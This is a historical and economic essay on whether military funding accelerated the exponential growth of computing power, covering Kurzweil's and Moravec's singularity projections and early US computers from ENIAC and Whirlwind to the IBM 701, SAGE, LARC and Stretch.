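# Defence funding and the exponential growth of computing power

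## What trend do singularity arguments extend?

Since the 1940s, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor in every equal stretch of years. Several writers have extended this trend into the future and concluded that it leads to a technological singularity, a period in which machine intelligence makes technical change too fast for people to foresee or follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, traces the idea to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of the 1960s, in which machines design their own successors. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec added a measured trend and a date.

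Armed forces, weapons laboratories and codebreaking agencies, most of them American, paid for much of the early work behind that trend. If their budgets drove the growth of computing, forecasters may not be able to assume that it will continue on its own. Some who extend the trend clearly think it will. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who keeps Kurzweil's chart up to date, writes in *The Moore’s Law Update* (2024) that Moore's law is "not just exogenous to the economy" but the reason the economy grows. On that view, wars and budgets hardly matter. Alternatively, the chart may show what particular buyers were willing to pay for, in which case a forecaster has to ask who will pay next.

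### Four measures of growth

People use "exponential growth in computing" for at least four different things. Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer prints a whole electronic circuit at once, so adding more components takes little extra labour. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a graph of components per chip and projected a doubling every year until 1975. Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore had only four real data points, which showed 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for 1962 to 1965. The projection held, and later versions of the law stretched the interval to two years or slightly more. For each doubling, the manufacturer has to shrink a component's length and width to about 71 percent of their previous size.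 Twenty-five doublings put some 33 million times as many components on the same area.

Computing power is the number of standard calculations a machine performs per second. Engineers measure it in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or, for arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). It can grow faster than the number of components on a chip, because smaller transistors also switch faster. Kurzweil estimated that computing power therefore quadrupled in the two years that Moore's law took to double the component count.

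Most singularity arguments extend the trend in price-performance, which is computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Kurzweil prefers this measure because it reflects improvements in the design of whole computers as well as in chips, and because he can trace it back to machines that had no chips.

The speed of the world's fastest computer depends on how much somebody will pay for a single machine. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the largest experimental supercomputers of that year at a few million MIPS and tens of millions of dollars each. A government can double the size of its biggest machine by doubling its budget, even if computing gets no cheaper.

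By Moravec's figures, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet the power available to a typical program in his own field, artificial intelligence, stayed near 1 MIPS because budgets shrank. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he recalls that "lavish post-Sputnik defense funding" gave researchers in the mid-1960s access to machines worth $10 million. In the 1970s, after the Vietnam war, they had to make do with $1 million machines, and by the late 1980s with $10,000 workstations. The computing power a researcher has is price-performance multiplied by budget, and here the budget fell about as fast as price-performance rose. The episode is also slight evidence against price-performance depending strongly on defence money, because it kept rising while the military cut back its support for these researchers, though they were a tiny part of the market.

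Writers report growth in incompatible units, so it helps to convert everything to a logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in a quantity's natural logarithm. If price-performance goes from P₁ to P₂ in T years, then

g = ln(P₂ / P₁) / T, and doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g.

A logarithmic rate of 69 percent a year means doubling every year, and 35 percent means doubling every two years. An ordinary compound rate r converts to a logarithmic rate by g = ln(1 + r), so growth of 50 percent a year is a logarithmic rate of 41 percent, with a doubling time of 1.7 years. The doubling time also depends on the choice of "standard calculation". AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar every 5.6 years but in FLOPS per dollar only every 7.7 years. Those are doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years for the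 same industry over much the same period.

### From a price curve to a date

The argument needs a plot of price-performance over a long period, an estimate of the computing power that matches a human brain, and an extension of the line to the point where that much power becomes cheap.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, some ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. At the pace of the late 1990s, that much computing power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Moravec looked for a price that low because he reasoned that a humanlike machine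 makes economic sense only once it is cheaper than a human. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, by 2009 he was allowing another 20 to 30 years, seemingly because he thought the fall in costs had slowed.

Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 2001 he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he used a rounder 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for one that reproduces the behaviour of individual neurons. His plot of 49 machines from across the twentieth century did not give a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It bent upward, and he fitted it with

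S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00],

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. For 2023 the formula gives about 10¹⁶, one human brain for $1,000. It puts a brain at one cent around 2037, and the capacity of the whole human race (10²⁶) at $1,000 around 2049.

Both brain estimates could be badly wrong, but Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay the result by only about nine years. This is right if computing power doubles every year or faster. If it doubles every two and a half years, the same error would mean a delay of twenty-five years. Large errors in the brain estimates therefore matter little only if computing power grows quickly.

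Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, depends partly on total spending on computation. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and expects yearly spending on computation, which already exceeded $10¹¹, to keep rising. Even if spending stayed at $10¹¹, a year's purchases at that price would add 10²⁵ calculations per second, a tenth of the capacity he attributes to all human brains combined. He grants that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and expects detailed brain scans to supply much of the software.

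### Kurzweil's equations

A small model in the 2005 appendix explains why the growth should continue. V is the power of computation per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the power available for producing it:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t). Knowledge and price-performance then both grow exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. The equations have no budget term, so the growth they describe drives itself.

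A constant rate did not fit his data, however, and so Kurzweil added N, the resources that people devote to computation, which he lets grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is now

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃ / c₄) exp(c₄t)],

a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He also considers equations such as dW/dt = W², which reach infinity at a finite date, and sets them aside because matter and energy are finite. His Singularity is a metaphor for change that people cannot follow, with no literal infinity in it.

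In the second version, dividing the equation for dW/dt by W gives a logarithmic growth rate of c₁c₂N, so the pace of progress is proportional to total spending. A temporary surge of spending leaves price-performance permanently higher than it would have been, while a lasting addition raises the growth rate for as long as it lasts. The algebra is the same whether a bank or an air force spends the money, and it does not explain why N should grow. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil explains that growth by arguing that cheaper computation attracts more resources and that "a competitive marketplace" supplies the drive. That may describe 2001 well, but whether it describes 1950 is a historical question that the fitted curve cannot settle, since the only variable in the formula for S is the calendar year.

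So the best-known mathematical case for extending the trend already contains a place for defence budgets. I would not lean on it too heavily.

The model has no diminishing returns, so the thousandth research group adds as much as the first. Kurzweil did not estimate the model's constants from spending figures.

### Wars and depressions on the chart

Kurzweil has described the part played by war in different ways. In a 1995 talk about the British codebreaking machines, published as *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), he concluded that machine intelligence emerged "fueled by the exigencies of war". He offered the step from the relay-based Robinson to the electronic Colossus, a 1,500-fold gain in speed by his reckoning, as a dramatic example of Moore's law. The 2005 appendix describes the Great Depression as "a fairly weak cycle" on top of exponential growth, but there he is discussing the economy,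 not computers. By the time of the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he had extended the claim to computing, saying "You don't see any evidence of impact" from the Depression, either world war or the Cold War. The transcript of a later public event, *Transcendent Man LIVE*, describes the curve as running smoothly "through war and peace". In *The Singularity Is Far*, however, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives his impression that Kurzweil acknowledges snags in his curves at times such as the Depression and the Second World War.

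By Moravec's figures, calculation improved a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, which means progress was twice as fast in the second period on a logarithmic scale. He writes that the pace "quickened" with the electronic computers of the Second World War.

| Series | Period | Logarithmic rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1900–1940 | 17% | 4.0 years |
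| Moravec | 1940–1980 | 35% | 2.0 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 essay | 1910–1950 | 23% | 3 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 essay | 1950–1966 | 35% | 2 years |
| Kurzweil, 2001 essay | around 2001 | 69% | 1 year |

One of Kurzweil's periods ends in 1950, so it averages the war years with the three decades before them. The economist William Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found a much sharper acceleration around the war than Kurzweil did. This doesn't prove that military funding caused the acceleration, because electronic switching arrived at the same time and might have arrived anyway.

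The effect of the Cold War is even harder to see on a chart. The Cold War lasted for most of the period in which electronic computers have existed, and a steady influence would not visibly bend the trend. There is also no trend line for a world without the Cold War to compare with the real one. Some of the data points come from military machines. The source list for Kurzweil's 2005 chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes a history of computers in the US Army's Ordnance Corps and another of computing at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Brooks suggests a more ordinary reason for the smoothness of the later decades. Once everyone in the industry knew Moore's law, memory makers knew when customers would expect the next size of chip, and computer designers planned their products around that date. These shared expectations could keep the trend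 regular even as the buyers changed.

The newest version of the chart, in Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), avoids the wartime break because it starts in 1939. Kurzweil chose that date to compare only programmable computers, and he plots only the best price-performance achieved, in constant 2023 dollars. In a note beside the chart, he adds that rough figures for older devices extend the trend back to the 1880s. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had eighteen years earlier, in 2005, which is a doubling every sixteen months. He still dates the Singularity to 2045.

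That is very fast growth, but it is slower than Kurzweil's earlier curve. His 2005 formula implies a gain of roughly 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times what he reports. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares levels instead of gains and finds, using Kurzweil's own data, that price-performance in 2023 was two orders of magnitude below the forecast. He now describes the line as roughly straight, whereas in 2001 the upward bend was his main discovery. The post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* acknowledges recent analyses with doubling times of two to three years, but adds a 2023 graphics chip to Kurzweil's old plot and argues that the original upward-bending trend persists. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish technology researcher, has disputed the fit from the start.

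### The learning curve

Economists have another way to explain falling costs, and in it purchases do the work. The learning curve is the tendency of unit cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b),

where a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly producers learn. Suppose the first unit costs $100 and b is 0.322. Each doubling then cuts the cost by 20 percent, so the second unit costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51.

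The formula relates cost to cumulative output, not to time. Costs fall exponentially over the years only if cumulative output grows exponentially, and the logarithmic rate at which they fall is b times the rate at which output grows. An early order therefore lowers costs much more than a late one of the same size. A military order for 1,000 units, placed when the industry has made only 1,000, doubles cumulative output and cuts the cost by a fifth. The same order placed after the millionth unit cuts it by about 0.03%. Procurement, the buying of finished products, could therefore have been important early on even if the amounts look trivial beside later sales. However, the formula alone cannot show that rising output caused the fall in cost, because cheaper chips sell better, so a fall that came from research would also coincide with rising output.

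### An earlier start, a step up or a steeper line

Defence money might have started the rapid growth of computing sooner than civilian buyers would have. It might have brought progress forward once, on a path that was already rising, which economists call a level effect. Or it might have caused a lasting increase in the yearly rate of progress, which they call a growth effect.

Suppose computing power for the money doubles every two years. If a weapons programme makes computers four times as good for the money as they would otherwise have been, and then ends, the industry stays four years ahead but its growth rate does not change. Similarly, if defence funding starts the trend earlier, the industry is ahead by the number of years civilian buyers would have waited. In both cases, a forecaster can still extend the same growth rate after the funding ends. Now suppose instead that defence spending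 raised the annual logarithmic growth rate from 30 to 35 percent. Computers would be about seven times better than they would otherwise have been after forty years, and about fifty-five times better after eighty. If the funding ends and no other buyer replaces it, the rate falls back to 30 percent, and the error in a forecast that assumes 35 percent grows every year.

Different evidence would support each of these possibilities. A growth effect should show up as slower progress wherever defence funding was withdrawn and not replaced, or as faster progress in countries that had more of it. A level effect should show up as a jump around a particular programme. An earlier start would be almost invisible in the later curve, so the evidence for it has to come from the history of the first machines, including who was willing to pay for an electronic computer in the 1940s and who had the chance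 and declined.

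## Who paid for the first electronic computers?

Several groups in the United States began trying to calculate with electronics in the late 1930s without military money. The National Cash Register company (NCR), which made office machines, set two engineers, Joseph Desch and Robert Mumma, to work on arithmetic with vacuum tubes. These glass valves, used in radios, could switch a current far faster than the relays and wheels in ordinary calculators. By 1940 Desch and Mumma had built a prototype. NCR also sponsored a similar project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), IBM had a small research effort, and John Atanasoff at Iowa State University had a working electronic adder.

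The war interrupted most of this work, as the economist Kenneth Flamm recounts in *Military Roots* (1988), a chapter of his history *Creating the Computer*. The MIT researchers left for the nuclear programme. Desch and Mumma moved to a calculator for the Army, and at the end of 1942 the Navy took over their laboratory to build codebreaking machines, despite the Army's protests. Nobody can know how far NCR would have got by 1945 without the war. But when the Navy asked the company to keep supplying high-speed machines after the war, it refused and returned to office equipment, which was profitable.

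### Firing tables and ENIAC

The Army wanted a fast calculator to prepare firing tables for its artillery. Gun crews use these tables to aim, and every combination of weapon and ammunition needs its own. According to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), the Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland prepared the tables with desk calculators and a differential analyser, a machine that solves equations by modelling them with moving parts. In 1942 the laboratory hired a second analyser at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering and ran both day and night, but still could not keep up.

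John Mauchly, who taught at the Moore School, proposed an electronic calculator in August 1942, but both the school and the laboratory ignored him. He tried again in the spring of 1943, backed by Herman Goldstine, the Army's representative at the school, and the Army signed a contract within two months. Flamm suspects that the loss of the NCR laboratory had changed the Army's mind, though he infers this from the dates. The leading experts opposed the project. Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most wartime research, was fiercely against it, and one of Bush's MIT colleagues thought electronic equipment too unreliable for computation.

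The first contract committed $61,700 for six months of research and a report. Nine supplements raised the total to $486,804, but Flamm puts the cost of the system at almost $800,000. The result was ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, which had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and could do 5,000 additions a second. To give it a new problem, operators had to reset switches and replug cables by hand. The Moore School dedicated the machine in February 1946, too late for any of the firing tables that had justified it.

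The Army paid for a machine that established scientists thought would fail, and kept paying as its cost grew about eightfold. It is hard to name a company that would have done the same in 1943, but the most likely one was working for the Navy, so this is weaker evidence that the machine needed military funding than it seems.

### The stored-program design

ENIAC could store only twenty numbers, and by late 1944 the Army had agreed to pay for a successor, EDVAC. Its memory would hold the instructions as well as the data, so operators could change the program without rewiring the machine. John von Neumann, who was also working on the atomic bomb, wrote up the design in June 1945. According to the Army history's chapter on EDVAC, his report divided a computer into five parts: arithmetic, control, memory, input and output. Most computers still follow this plan.

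The Army paid for the report under the ENIAC contract, and copies circulated widely. Mauchly and his chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, later wanted patents on the ideas, as did von Neumann. The Army's lawyers ruled that too much time had passed since publication and that the design belonged to the public, so anyone could build a stored-program computer without a licence. Maurice Wilkes attended a six-week course at the Moore School in 1946, then returned to England and modelled his machine, EDSAC, on EDVAC. EDSAC ran well before EDVAC, which began regular work only in 1952, after its cost had risen from $100,000 to $467,000.

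Von Neumann meanwhile began building another computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Army and Navy paid for most of it, with help from the Institute and later from the Atomic Energy Commission. The sponsors had working drawings sent to five other centres, including Los Alamos and the University of Illinois, which built their own versions. Engineers in Sweden, Israel, Australia and Moscow made unofficial copies.

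In *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, the economist David Mowery (2011) attributes this openness to the US military's belief that it would need a large industry and research community to make use of computers. He cites the minutes of an October 1945 meeting at the Ballistic Research Laboratory, where participants proposed declassifying ENIAC's logical design as soon as the machine worked. The spillover from these two projects was probably worth more than the machines themselves. Keeping EDVAC secret would have saved the Army no money, and other engineers would have learned far less from it.

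### Flamm's list of nineteen machines

Flamm listed at least nineteen government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955. Mowery reprints the list, from which these are some of the entries:

| Machine | First operated | Estimated cost | Source of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1945 | $750,000 | Army |
| SEAC | 1950 | $188,000 | Air Force |
| UNIVAC | 1951 | $400,000–500,000 | Army, through the Census Bureau; Air Force |
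| Whirlwind | 1951 | $4–5 million | Navy, Air Force |
| Institute for Advanced Study | 1951 | $650,000 | Army, Navy, RCA, Atomic Energy Commission |
| CALDIC | 1951 | $95,000 | Navy |
| EDVAC | 1952 | $467,000 | Army |
| ERA 1103 | 1953 | $895,000 | Navy and National Security Agency |
| IBM NORC | 1955 | $2.5 million | Navy |

All nineteen early computers received money from the Army, the Navy or the Air Force, even those that look civilian. The National Bureau of Standards, which was responsible for weights and measures, built SEAC, but the Air Force paid for it. The first UNIVAC went to the Census Bureau, but Flamm traces the money to the Army.

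To gauge what share of all computers the government funded, Flamm looked at the roughly eighty organisations that produced computers in the United States during the 1950s. He found that the military or its contractors had funded or bought the first machines that most of them made. Engineering Research Associates (ERA), a company founded by former Navy codebreakers, accounted for an estimated 80 percent of the value of computers sold in the country through 1952.

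By 1950 the government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computer research and development. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts this at three times what industry spent. The dollar figure is a rough estimate by Flamm, who started from the budgets of Whirlwind and ERA and assumed that together they made up a third to a half of the military total.

A large company could have afforded the cheaper machines. SEAC, the first stored-program computer in regular operation in the United States, cost $188,000. IBM had already financed the start of the Harvard Mark I, a relay calculator with an original budget of $100,000, before the Navy took it over. After the war IBM built another giant calculator, the partly electronic SSEC, at its own expense. But companies had no reason to expect customers. Seventeen firms and various individuals declined to invest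 in ERA before its founders found a backer with Navy connections. Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard machine, doubted that there would ever be enough work for more than one or two computers of the kind Eckert and Mauchly wanted to build. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, the prevailing opinion as late as 1950 was that eight or ten computers would be enough for everyone.

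Eckert and Mauchly disagreed, and in 1946 they left the university to sell computers to business. They were right about the demand. The market-research company A. C. Nielsen was interested in automating its tabulation that year, and customers eventually took forty-six UNIVACs. But the partners did not have enough money to last until then. To raise cash, they agreed to build a small computer for Northrop Aircraft, which wanted it to guide an Air Force missile. Building it cost them $278,000, but the fee was fixed at $100,000. Early in 1950, desperate for money, they sold their company to the office-equipment maker Remington Rand, which delivered the first UNIVAC a year later.

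Their story supports the idea that defence money gave computing an earlier start. Business demand existed in the late 1940s, but it was too uncertain to pay for the years of development needed before a sale. The story also suggests that the wait for civilian buyers might have been fairly short, since Remington Rand took over the project before any UNIVAC had proved successful.

In 1953 a political quarrel over the National Bureau of Standards, set off by its tests of a battery additive, led the government to end the military transfers that had paid for most of the bureau's computer work. Computer development there never recovered from the loss. By then the industry hardly depended on the bureau's work, because UNIVAC, the ERA 1103 and IBM's first large computer were already reaching customers.

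### Whirlwind and the need for a better memory

Whirlwind, by far the most expensive of the early American projects, began as a flight simulator. In 1944 the Navy asked MIT for a simulator that could imitate any aircraft, to avoid needing a separate one for each design. Jay Forrester, the engineer in charge, first planned an analogue machine, which would represent quantities by voltages and the positions of moving parts. He found that it would be too slow, and he switched to a digital computer after hearing about ENIAC and EDVAC.

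This computer had to work in real time. A scientist solving an equation can wait an extra hour, or run the program again if a tube fails. But a simulator has to respond while the pilot is still moving the controls, and an air-defence computer has to process each radar report before the aircraft has flown far from where the radar detected it. Faster arithmetic does not help much if the processor spends most of its time waiting for numbers from memory.

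EDVAC and similar machines stored numbers as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury. Electronics at the far end of each tube sent the pulses round again. To read a number, the machine had to wait until it came out. In EDVAC each tube held eight numbers that emerged 48 microseconds apart, so a full circuit took 384 microseconds and the average wait was about 190. Engineers could avoid the wait by storing charges on the face of a cathode-ray tube, where a beam could go straight to any spot. Forrester's group built tubes of this kind for Whirlwind, but they were expensive, held little and often failed.

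In 1949 Forrester turned to small magnetic rings called cores. Each core stored one binary digit, a 0 or a 1, as the direction of its magnetism. The cores sat at the crossings of a grid of wires. To select one, the computer sent a current along one row and another along one column. Each current was too weak to flip a core by itself, so only the core where the two met received enough current to flip. The computer could therefore reach every core equally quickly, without having to keep mercury at a steady temperature or renew a fading charge. By 1953 core memory had replaced all of Whirlwind's storage tubes and could deliver a number in 9 microseconds, about a twentieth of EDVAC's average wait.

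By then Whirlwind had nearly lost its funding. MIT's request for the 1949 financial year came to roughly 80 percent of the mathematics budget of the Office of Naval Research, which had taken over the project. The office cut the request, and in 1950 a review panel concluded that the computer had no suitable mission. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, and then the Korean War saved the project. The Air Force now needed a way to track incoming bombers, and it took over most of the cost. According to the National Research Council, the Navy office spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind in all and the Air Force $13.8 million.

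Others besides Forrester thought of using magnetic cores. In 1949, An Wang, at Aiken's Harvard laboratory, described a magnetic-core memory, and Jan Rajchman explored similar ideas at the electronics company RCA. Someone would probably have developed core memory without Whirlwind. But Wang's laboratory relied largely on military contracts, and RCA was also working on a memory tube for von Neumann's computer, so neither case shows what a purely civilian industry would have done. Forrester's version was technically better, and he had a sponsor who needed it urgently and a machine to try it in. The National Research Council points out that core memory came more from Whirlwind's demands than from advances in materials science.

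Core memory displaced every other kind of main memory within five years of its introduction in Whirlwind, and it remained dominant until 1973. MIT licensed the invention to most of the industry and earned $25 million in royalties on non-government sales, which in unadjusted dollars is more than the Navy and Air Force together had spent on Whirlwind. This looks like a level effect, since a military programme brought one large improvement forward and the whole industry then used it for most of two decades.

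### SAGE

The Air Force built its air-defence network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), around a production version of Whirlwind. Radar stations sent their readings to direction centres over telephone lines. A computer in each centre combined the readings and displayed aircraft positions on screens, where operators could select a target with a light gun. Each centre had a second computer on standby in case the first failed.

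The first SAGE centre opened in 1958, and the Air Force completed the network in 1963, at an estimated cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then military planners feared missiles more than bombers, and SAGE was largely obsolete as a defence system because it could not defend against missiles.

IBM built fifty-six computers for SAGE, but how much it earned from them is uncertain. The National Research Council puts the figure at over $500 million, and the Computer History Museum puts it at more than $1 billion over the life of the system. In its own account of the project, IBM gives a price of $30 million per machine, which would come to about $1.7 billion. Even the lowest of these figures equals twenty-five years of government spending on computer research at the 1950 rate. IBM also reports that SAGE brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and that more than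 7,000 of its employees were working on it by 1958.

IBM learned how to manufacture core memory in quantity and used it in commercial computers almost at once. In 1954, four years before the first SAGE centre opened, it announced two computers with core memory, the 704 and the 705, according to the History of Computer Communications site. IBM also drew on experience with SAGE for SABRE, the airline reservation system it marketed in 1964. Like an air-defence centre, a reservation system receives messages from many places at once and has to answer each while somebody waits.

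IBM's account also credits SAGE with contributing to tape storage, the programming language Fortran and the System/360 family of computers. The claim about tape is doubtful, because IBM's engineers started work on a computer with magnetic tape in 1949, before SAGE existed.

People who worked on SAGE took much of what they had learned with them when they left. The System Development Corporation, which the RAND Corporation spun off to write the software, had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other employers. Its policy was not to match higher salary offers. Kenneth Olsen, who had worked on Whirlwind, founded Digital Equipment Corporation and later described the company as based entirely on Whirlwind technology.

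### Expected orders for the IBM 701 and 650

IBM came late to electronic computers. It had about 90 percent of the market for office machines, its accounting equipment was very profitable, and its managers saw no commercial market for such large machines. Thomas Watson Jr., the son of the company's head, pushed for electronics anyway. By the end of 1949 a group of young engineers had his support for the Tape Processing Machine, a business computer with magnetic tape. IBM paid for the project, but it still benefited from earlier military work because Ralph Palmer, who had recruited the group, had learned his electronics in the Navy's wartime codebreaking laboratory.

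When the Korean War broke out in 1950, IBM surveyed the government's computing needs. Watson persuaded his father that there was enough demand for about twenty machines, and the company moved engineers from the tape machine to a scientific computer called the Defense Calculator and later the 701. IBM paid for the development itself, counting on government sales. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had each given some assurance that they would take at least one. The 701 followed the logical structure of the Institute for Advanced Study machine and reused parts of the tape design. IBM demonstrated it in 1952 and had built nineteen by 1954. Each rented for $20,000 a month, while IBM's other machines rented for around $300.

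Expected military orders drew private money into a product that IBM's managers would not have backed for business customers alone. They gave IBM a large scientific computer sooner but probably delayed its business machine, the 702, which appeared in 1954. The contracts that followed must have done more for IBM's manufacturing than the 701 did. An order for fifty-six SAGE computers, each far bigger than a 701, multiplied the company's experience of building large machines several times over, at the stage when a learning curve falls fastest.

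The smaller IBM 650, announced in 1953, was the first mass-produced computer and the most commercial of its generation, but the prospect of government orders still helped persuade IBM to build it. The company forecast total sales of 250, and its Washington office committed to selling 50 of those to the government. By Mowery's figures, IBM eventually sold 1,800.

The fifty machines the government was expected to order would have been less than 3 percent of those sales. IBM needed those orders only because nobody knew how many businesses wanted a small computer, and the expected orders reduced the risk of producing one. The 650's main memory, a rotating magnetic drum, also relied partly on technology that ERA had developed for the Navy and licensed to IBM.

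Military orders did not decide who would dominate the industry. ERA had far more of them than IBM at the start. It offered its first computer for commercial sale with no documentation, no operating system and almost no means of input or output except paper tape, and sold none of that model to business. Its engineers were used to buyers who had specified the machine themselves and could work out how to use it. IBM had decades of experience in selling, installing and servicing office equipment, and its factories already made punched-card machines. Mowery attributes much of IBM's lead by the late 1950s to these strengths, alongside the federal money.

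### The federal share of computer research

Flamm also estimated that between 1949 and 1959, federal funds paid for 59 percent of the combined computer research and development at seven large firms: General Electric, IBM, Sperry Rand (the successor to Remington Rand), AT&T, Raytheon, RCA and Computer Control Corporation. This figure includes money from civilian agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission, so the armed forces' share was somewhat lower. It excludes universities such as MIT, where much of the most original work took place.

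The federal share then fell unevenly. In 1963 the government still funded 35 percent of computer research and development at IBM, 40 percent at Control Data and 50 percent at Burroughs, while Honeywell and RCA paid for most of their own. The National Research Council puts the federal share for the whole industry at about 25 percent in the mid-1970s and at a low of 15 percent in 1979, followed by a recovery to about 20 percent by 1983, during the Reagan administration's military build-up. Commercial sales had grown so fast that the federal share would have fallen even if federal funding had held steady.

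Government purchases of computers became less important sooner than government research funding did. By 1966, federal installations made up at most 10 percent of the computers in use in the United States. But Flamm found that the government was still paying for about 40 percent of computer research in the early 1980s, excluding the development of particular products, which is most of what companies call research and development.

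## How far did bomb designers and codebreakers push the fastest machines?

The government's share of computer purchases fell quickly overall but stayed high for longer at the top of the market. IBM sold eight of its Stretch supercomputers in the early 1960s. Four went to nuclear research and development, two to other military research centres, one to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, and one to the Weather Bureau. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives these figures in *Knowing Machines*, where he studies how far the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore shaped the fastest computers. If military customers sped up the progress of computing anywhere, the effect should be easiest to find among these machines, because they were most of the market for them.

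### Bomb simulations and coded messages

To simulate a bomb, designers divide it into a mesh of small cells. The computer then calculates how temperature, pressure and other quantities change in every cell over a long series of tiny time steps. Some quantities are very small and others very large, so the computer stores them as floating-point numbers, each with a string of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. Before adding two of these numbers, the computer has to line up their decimal points, which is slow without special circuits.

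The work per time step is the number of cells multiplied by the operations each cell needs. MacKenzie gives typical figures for two generations of weapons programs, which the laboratories call codes:

| | Early 1960s | Around 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the mesh | 2,500 (50 × 50) | 125,000 (50 × 50 × 50) |
| Quantities stored for each cell | 15 | 200 |
| Operations per cell per time step | 200 | 20,000 |
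| Numbers held in memory | 37,500 | 25 million |
| Operations per time step | 500,000 | 2.5 billion |

Even a supercomputer doing a billion operations a second would need 2.5 seconds for one step of the later code, and halving the width of the cells would multiply the work by eight. The time designers allowed for a run hardly changed over the decades. Large simulations ran overnight or at weekends, and when a faster computer arrived, designers used a finer mesh or more detailed physics until a run took just as long as before. The laboratories were therefore always ready to buy faster machines.

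The laboratories also ran Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to follow processes such as a nuclear chain reaction. In these programs, the computer constantly has to choose its next step based on the result it has just calculated. These choices, called branches, caused trouble for several of the machines that the laboratories paid for.

Codebreakers rarely need fractions. A typical job is to line up two streams of characters, count the places where they match, then shift one stream along and count again. Samuel Snyder (1977) writes in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* that in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, emphasised fast multiplication, while the NSA needed to move large volumes of data and perform many kinds of logical operation on them. Snyder worked for the NSA and its predecessors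 from 1936 to 1964, and his article first appeared in one of the agency's own journals.

### LARC and Stretch

In the mid-1950s Livermore's founder, Edward Teller, and its head of computing, Sidney Fernbach, asked manufacturers for a machine a hundred times as powerful as any existing system. Teller insisted on transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Remington Rand won the contract with a bid of $2.85 million, then spent $19 million developing the Livermore Automatic Research Computer, or LARC.

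LARC met its detailed specification, but when it was ready, it was only about twice as fast as the IBM 7090, an ordinary commercial product. At the usual pace of progress, that was a lead of a couple of years. Livermore bought one LARC and three 7090s. The only other LARC went to a Navy centre that designed ships and reactors.

IBM had also bid for LARC but made clear that it would rather build something more ambitious. It offered that machine, Stretch, to Los Alamos for less than it would cost to build. The goal was again a hundredfold gain over the fastest computers of the day, and eight Los Alamos employees worked full time on the design. Stretch missed its performance target and lost IBM a great deal of money.

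Both machines introduced pipelining. To execute an instruction, a computer fetches it, interprets it, fetches the data, does the operation and stores the result. Earlier computers finished all these steps before starting the next instruction. A pipelined computer overlaps them, interpreting one instruction while it fetches another, and Stretch could have up to eleven in progress at once. But at a branch, the computer does not yet know which instruction comes next, so the pipeline may have to stop or start again. Stretch ran Livermore's Monte Carlo code at a small fraction of the expected speed, and the laboratory tried unsuccessfully to cancel its order.

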